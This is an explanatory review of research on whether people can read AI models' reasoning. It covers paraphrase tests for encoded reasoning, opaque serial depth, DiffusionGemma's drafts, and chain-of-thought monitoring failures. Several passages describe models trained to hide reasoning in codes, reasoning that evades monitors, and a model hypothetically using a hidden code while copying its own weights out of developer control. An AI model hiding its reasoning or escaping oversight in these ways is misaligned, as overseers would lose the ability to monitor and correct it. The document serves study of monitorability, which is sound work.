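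The training step can also cause the test to miss a code. As Anwar and colleagues point out, the base model may fail to learn the code from a limited number of examples. The copy trained on the originals would then perform no better than the copy trained on the paraphrases, even though the original model relied on the code. Comparing the copy trained on the originals with the original model would help, although that copy could perform worse for other reasons. The same doubts apply to Anthropic's use of this procedure on Claude Opus 4.6.

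Evaluators can check a paraphrase test on a model that they know reasons in code, much as they check a probe with a planted signal. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to reason with a fixed codebook that replaced numbers and key words. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased the reasoning. If p is the probability that the model gives its answer after the original text, and p′ the probability that it gives the same answer after the paraphrase, the score is

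(log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

A score of 0 means that the paraphrase made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as the answer becomes impossible.

The score picked out the models trained to reason in code on three kinds of puzzle. But the signal was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, most visibly on the task of finding the largest island in a grid. This fading is a problem because developers would most want to catch a model that has learned its code well. Liu and colleagues note that such models were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the irregular results.

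Their score also exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99 to 97 per cent gives −0.50, while a fall from 50 to 30 per cent gives only −0.27. Because the researchers did not first train the model on paraphrases, unfamiliar wording could have caused part of the effect. They warn that a model trained intensively on one format may look unhealthy simply because a change moves it away from that format.

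### Rewriting an autoencoder's descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same idea to check their natural language autoencoder. Because its two modules are trained together, they could develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets a description differently than people do. The researchers altered the descriptions, gave them to the reconstructor, and measured the change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

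Shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, as paraphrasing did, and the drops did not grow as training went on. The reconstructor had learned from text in the verbalizer's style, so unfamiliar wording could explain some of these small drops.

Two other changes reduced reconstruction quality much more, and the loss may have grown late in training. One condensed each description to two or three sentences, and the other rewrote it to be coherent, which meant removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't take these losses as clear evidence of hidden content, because both changes delete information that a person could have read. For example, if a description mentions a children's poem about a rabbit and the summary mentions only a poem, the reconstructor loses a detail that was readable in the description.

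They are right that these two results can't count as evidence of a code, because the test requires a rewrite that keeps the readable meaning and neither change does. The coherence rewrite is more complicated because some of the claims it removes may be false. The researchers found that deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction more if the claim was related to the input text, though the results were noisy. For example, the invented reference to a set of Korean royal records still conveys that the passage is about Korean history. A person can infer that too, but only by treating the claim as a clue to the topic.

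If the loss did grow late in training, that too may have a cause other than hidden information. The writing got steadily worse, so a coherence rewrite would have had more to remove. A useful control would be to delete a similar amount of readable content at random and check whether reconstruction suffers as much.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

A paraphrase has to preserve a readable meaning, so the test doesn't work on text that people find meaningless. An evaluator can instead delete the text or replace it with readable reasoning. According to a comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, the results might seem to conflict because a model may write gibberish and ignore it, use gibberish that readable text could replace without loss, or depend on gibberish so much that removing it hurts performance. One model could move from the first case to the last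 as training continues.

The best-documented case of gibberish was mostly a technical fault. In a 2025 paper, Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1 often produced illegible reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post by nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment with Jose's code but used a different company's copy of the model. The experiment used 100 questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o rated each text's illegibility. The average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no text scored above 5, whereas many of the originals had scored above 7.

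The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 29 per cent overall and from 78 to 48 per cent on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. Part of the larger fall may be a selection effect, because the least legible texts tend to come from attempts that went wrong. Still, the first company had probably set up the model badly. Jose accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. In the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher reported similar difficulty reproducing the R1 result.

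The re-run doesn't show whether R1 was using the gibberish. Jose points out that illegible text might help a model more than no text but less than legible text. Nostalgebraist agrees, and suspects that the gibberish didn't help at all, but did not test this. One test would be to stop the model where its text becomes illegible, make it answer, and compare its accuracy with that of runs allowed to continue. Jose had earlier found very little overall link between legibility and correct answers across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, although on many individual questions the two were linked, positively on some and negatively on others.

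Illegible text can carry reasoning when researchers train a model to write it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) trained a model to reason in a simple cipher and recovered the content from the model's activations.

Strange text can also appear without a fault in the setup. Nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's o3 typically starts such questions in odd but readable language and soon drifts into much stranger text. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's report on its models, describes a milder change in Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Experts could probably still paraphrase text like this, but the denser it is, the more likely a paraphrase is to lose a detail that the model needs.

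### Turning text back into an activation

The paraphrase test also needs a way to turn the paraphrase back into a representation. A rewritten chain of thought can go straight back into the model's input, but the logit lens provides no way to convert a rewritten list of tokens into an activation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the test may be impossible for some architectures.

An evaluator could paraphrase the description of an activation, use an autoencoder's reconstructor to turn the paraphrase into an activation, and put that activation into the model. A fair test would compare it with one reconstructed from the original description, because every reconstruction loses something.

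Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how well the reconstructor worked on rewritten descriptions, but did not measure how well the model performed with the resulting activations. Their result is evidence against a private code between the two modules, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses only readable content. The reconstructions also miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the model may depend on some of that missing variation.

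## What a failure implies and what a pass leaves open

One extraction failure shows that a particular reader, using particular tools, does not fully understand a particular representation. GPT-5.2 couldn't tell when Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, but it was among the best methods at telling whether the reasoning was unusually long, so it could extract some information from the text.

To show that a node is wholly opaque, an evaluator would need failures on many kinds of question, including easy ones, and would need to know each time that the information was present. To show that no human could ever read it, they would also have to rule out that better tools, more expert readers or years of practice would help. A mathematical argument like the one for a strong cipher might do that, but only for people who don't have the key.

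The claim that a model is hiding something is a claim about why the content is hard to read. The Catalan program that adds ten to every number misleads people who take its output at face value, but it isn't concealing anything. Better evidence of concealment would be a model whose otherwise plain writing becomes obscure when it believes somebody is reading, though even that could be a habit from training. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that ordinary development already puts some pressure on models not to show bad intentions in their reasoning. For instance, training meant to improve the answers can also change the reasoning.

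### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between interpretable nodes, so it depends heavily on which nodes count as interpretable. They calculate it by breaking the model into simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the results added in pairs, and so on.

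A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and applies a function (1 step). The output unit multiplies and adds, which takes 3 steps.

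For a language model, the definition is

opaque serial depth = maxᵤ min_C (longest path through C)

where u is any interpretable node and C is any circuit that computes u from other interpretable nodes. The definition limits the size of C, since an enormous lookup table could otherwise make a long computation look short. Nobody can realistically find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound.

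Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. At its maximum input of 32,768 tokens, the 22 layers that look back only 512 tokens take 169 steps each, and the four that look at the whole text take 181. Handling the input and output takes another 48:

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

The bound for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the family, is 11,662. Both figures rest on the assumption that every token is interpretable, so the count restarts at each token, however long the chain of thought is.

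As an illustration, suppose evaluators decided that the tokens in a 1,000-token chain of thought were not interpretable. An opaque path could then run through all thousand forward passes, and the upper bound for the 1B model would be

1,000 × 4,490 = 4,490,000

or nearly 4.5 million. Nobody has shown that Gemma's tokens are unreadable, and an upper bound doesn't show that the model does such a long calculation.

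The bound also rises quickly even if only a few tokens are unreadable. Each forward pass takes in all the earlier text, so an opaque path can go from one unreadable token to a later one, skipping the readable tokens in between. Ten unreadable tokens scattered among the thousand would allow a path through eleven passes, or about 49,000 steps.

A single extraction failure does not justify multiplying the depth in this way. When Qwen writes "Therefore, the answer is 16", a reader can understand the 16 and still miss a sign that Qwen will go on checking. To do a long hidden calculation, a model would have to store each intermediate result in the part that readers miss and use it later. A failure shows that readers miss something, but not that the part they miss could carry such a calculation. The measure still requires a yes or no for every node, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that these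 decisions will probably involve significant judgement.

### A model whose depth depends on one judgement

Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, shows how much one such decision can matter. It revises each block of text up to 48 times. Each revision receives the previous draft's tokens and a vector for each position that blends the tokens the model predicts are likely there. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth both ways and compared it with that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on.

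| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between drafts is interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about a third as large.

To find out whether the vectors were interpretable, the researchers reduced each one to the tokens to which the model assigned a probability above 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks, so the rest of each vector wasn't necessary for those tasks. Even in the earliest drafts, more than 85 per cent of the tokens they kept matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text.

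This is good evidence that the vectors mostly contain readable guesses about the final text. But resemblance to the final text is only a proxy for whether a person would understand the vectors, and some of the tokens in early drafts remain unexplained. When the researchers kept the eight most likely tokens instead, many of those in later drafts had no clear connection to the final text. They were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that they carried reasoning.

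A reader may also need to see the drafts. In one task, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A person can easily read the 3 in the drafts, but it doesn't appear in the final answer.

### What training pushed a node to become

Evaluators can also judge a node by what training pushed it to be, without asking questions about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a node to be interpretable if training directly pushed it to imitate human writing or look good to people, and other pressures on it were weak. They give six examples in roughly decreasing order of interpretability.

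Sheffield and colleagues turn this idea into a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training begins. They call the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A node counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, and the developer does not then add new kinds of output or train the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks neither condition. The table gives the six examples with both verdicts.

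| Representation | What training pushed it towards | Expected to be interpretable? | Readable under NLS depth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought of a model trained only to imitate text and follow instructions | Human writing and human approval | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts from a text diffusion model | Human writing, one revision at a time | Yes | Only if nothing but tokens passes between drafts |
| Chain of thought of a reasoning model | Human writing, then success at tasks | Probably, for current models | Yes |
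| Blends of several likely tokens, used in place of single tokens | Human writing | Yes, though harder to use | No |
| Continuous vectors fed back in place of tokens | Depends on the method | Uncertain | No |
| Activations inside a transformer | Usefulness to later layers | No | No |

The two approaches differ most clearly on blends of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as interpretable because they still consist of tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because a model's original training never includes sums of several tokens' vectors, and such sums have no clear counterpart in language. They classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model for a similar reason. They welcome methods for interpreting its vectors, but doubt that these can fully replace a readable chain of thought and expect them to work less well on larger models.

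Reasoning models rank third because of their reinforcement learning, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it still shapes the text much less than imitating human writing does. Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning could make vectors like DiffusionGemma's less interpretable too.

By design, NLS depth does not account for this risk. If a chain of thought turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning, its tokens still count as readable. So even a well-established extraction failure would not change NLS depth, though it could greatly raise opaque serial depth if evaluators used question answering to decide what was readable. Sheffield and colleagues considered also requiring legible text, but they lean against it because developers could not know the result in advance and might train the text to look like clean English, which could make it a less faithful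 account of the model's reasoning.

Training on human writing doesn't guarantee that people can understand everything a model learns from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that people write about experimental results, which depend on physical laws as well as on what the writers understood. A model could in principle infer something about those laws that nobody yet knows. The researchers expect such effects to be negligible in practice.

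The bounds also depend on what counts as one step. Sheffield and colleagues allow each step to be any function of two 32-bit values, which lets them combine several operations into one. Their bounds for the two kinds of layer in Gemma 3 1B are 73 and 79 steps instead of 169 and 181. The bound for all the layers together is then 1,922 steps, so a thousand unreadable tokens would give a bound of about 1.9 million steps instead of 4.5 million.

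Depth comparisons are more informative when they use a single method. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think a moderate increase in depth may have contributed to Astra's low monitorability scores, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

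### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may fail to extract information because they haven't yet learned how. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's activations for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

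Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many ways in which the game could continue. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the better and worse lines. Such a vector represents something that the better line has more of, which may be part of a plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors could satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

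They then selected vectors that looked useful and new. To test usefulness, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test novelty, they kept only vectors they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

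Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters received no name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
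|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25 to 47 per cent. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

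The evidence that the teaching worked is fairly weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be eight or more rises about 5 per cent of the time. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think players at this level do that anyway. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

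Teaching failed for some concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes one about gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

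The grandmasters saw chess positions, not the activations, so their early mistakes were not extraction failures in the strict sense. The study still suggests that strong players could learn something from AlphaZero's activations that they had mostly missed, so an evaluator who reports that people can't extract some information should say how much teaching those people had. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could eventually learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the concepts they found.

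A person can also learn to use a concept without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. A grandmaster who finds the right moves might still be unable to answer other questions about the vector that produced the puzzles.

### Searches that find no failures

If a search finds no extraction failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely it was to find one. Suppose an evaluator starts out 30 per cent confident that a reader has a gap in understanding, and the search would expose such a gap with probability s. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a gap falls to

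0.3(1 − s) / (0.3(1 − s) + 0.7)

This is about 4 per cent for a thorough search (s = 0.9) and about 26 per cent for a weak one (s = 0.2), so the evaluator learns very little when a weak search finds nothing. Evaluators can estimate s by planting content they know readers will struggle with and measuring how often the search detects the problem, though planted content may be easier to find than the model's own.

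In the best-known pass, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to hide reasoning their task required. Text can in theory carry messages that no efficient reader can detect without a key, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers who fine-tuned a model to hide its reasoning this way would eventually succeed. A pass therefore applies to the model as tested and may not hold after further training.

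A pass on one kind of question may also be weak evidence about another. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records. To test whether a necessary chain of thought was informative, they used cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis if it answered immediately. They then removed one fact from a record, ran the model at least 1,000 times with and without that fact, and used the change in accuracy to calculate the minimum share of correct answers it influenced, as Guan and colleagues do for hints.

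On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason.

The model might have done its visible reasoning first and used the patient's sex only at the end. To check, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed up to the point where the answer had settled, then added the missing fact. Adding it there produced about 7 per cent of the total effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention it.

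Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is reliable evidence about a property only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on that property. They think the 2025 experiments on hiding reasoning very likely tested that case. If so, the models' difficulty hiding their reasoning gives little assurance that a chain of thought would reveal a fact that slightly biases many steps, as the patient's sex may have done.

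These are monitoring failures, but they have not been shown to be extraction failures. Nobody has shown that a single chain of thought contains enough information to tell whether the patient's sex affected it, and the influence may be visible only across many runs. The experiments also used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. The scoring makes one kind of pass too easy, because a model that named every fact in the record as influential would get full marks.

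Good average performance can also hide problems that are too rare to affect it. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model could do equally well with paraphrased reasoning and still use a hidden code on rare, high-stakes occasions, such as when trying to copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

A low opaque serial depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the procedure either. Engels and colleagues saw DiffusionGemma correct an answer from 9 to 8 as it filled in the reasoning that came after the answer, but the model's drafts don't show how it used that reasoning. The measure doesn't capture this because it counts only the steps between readable nodes.
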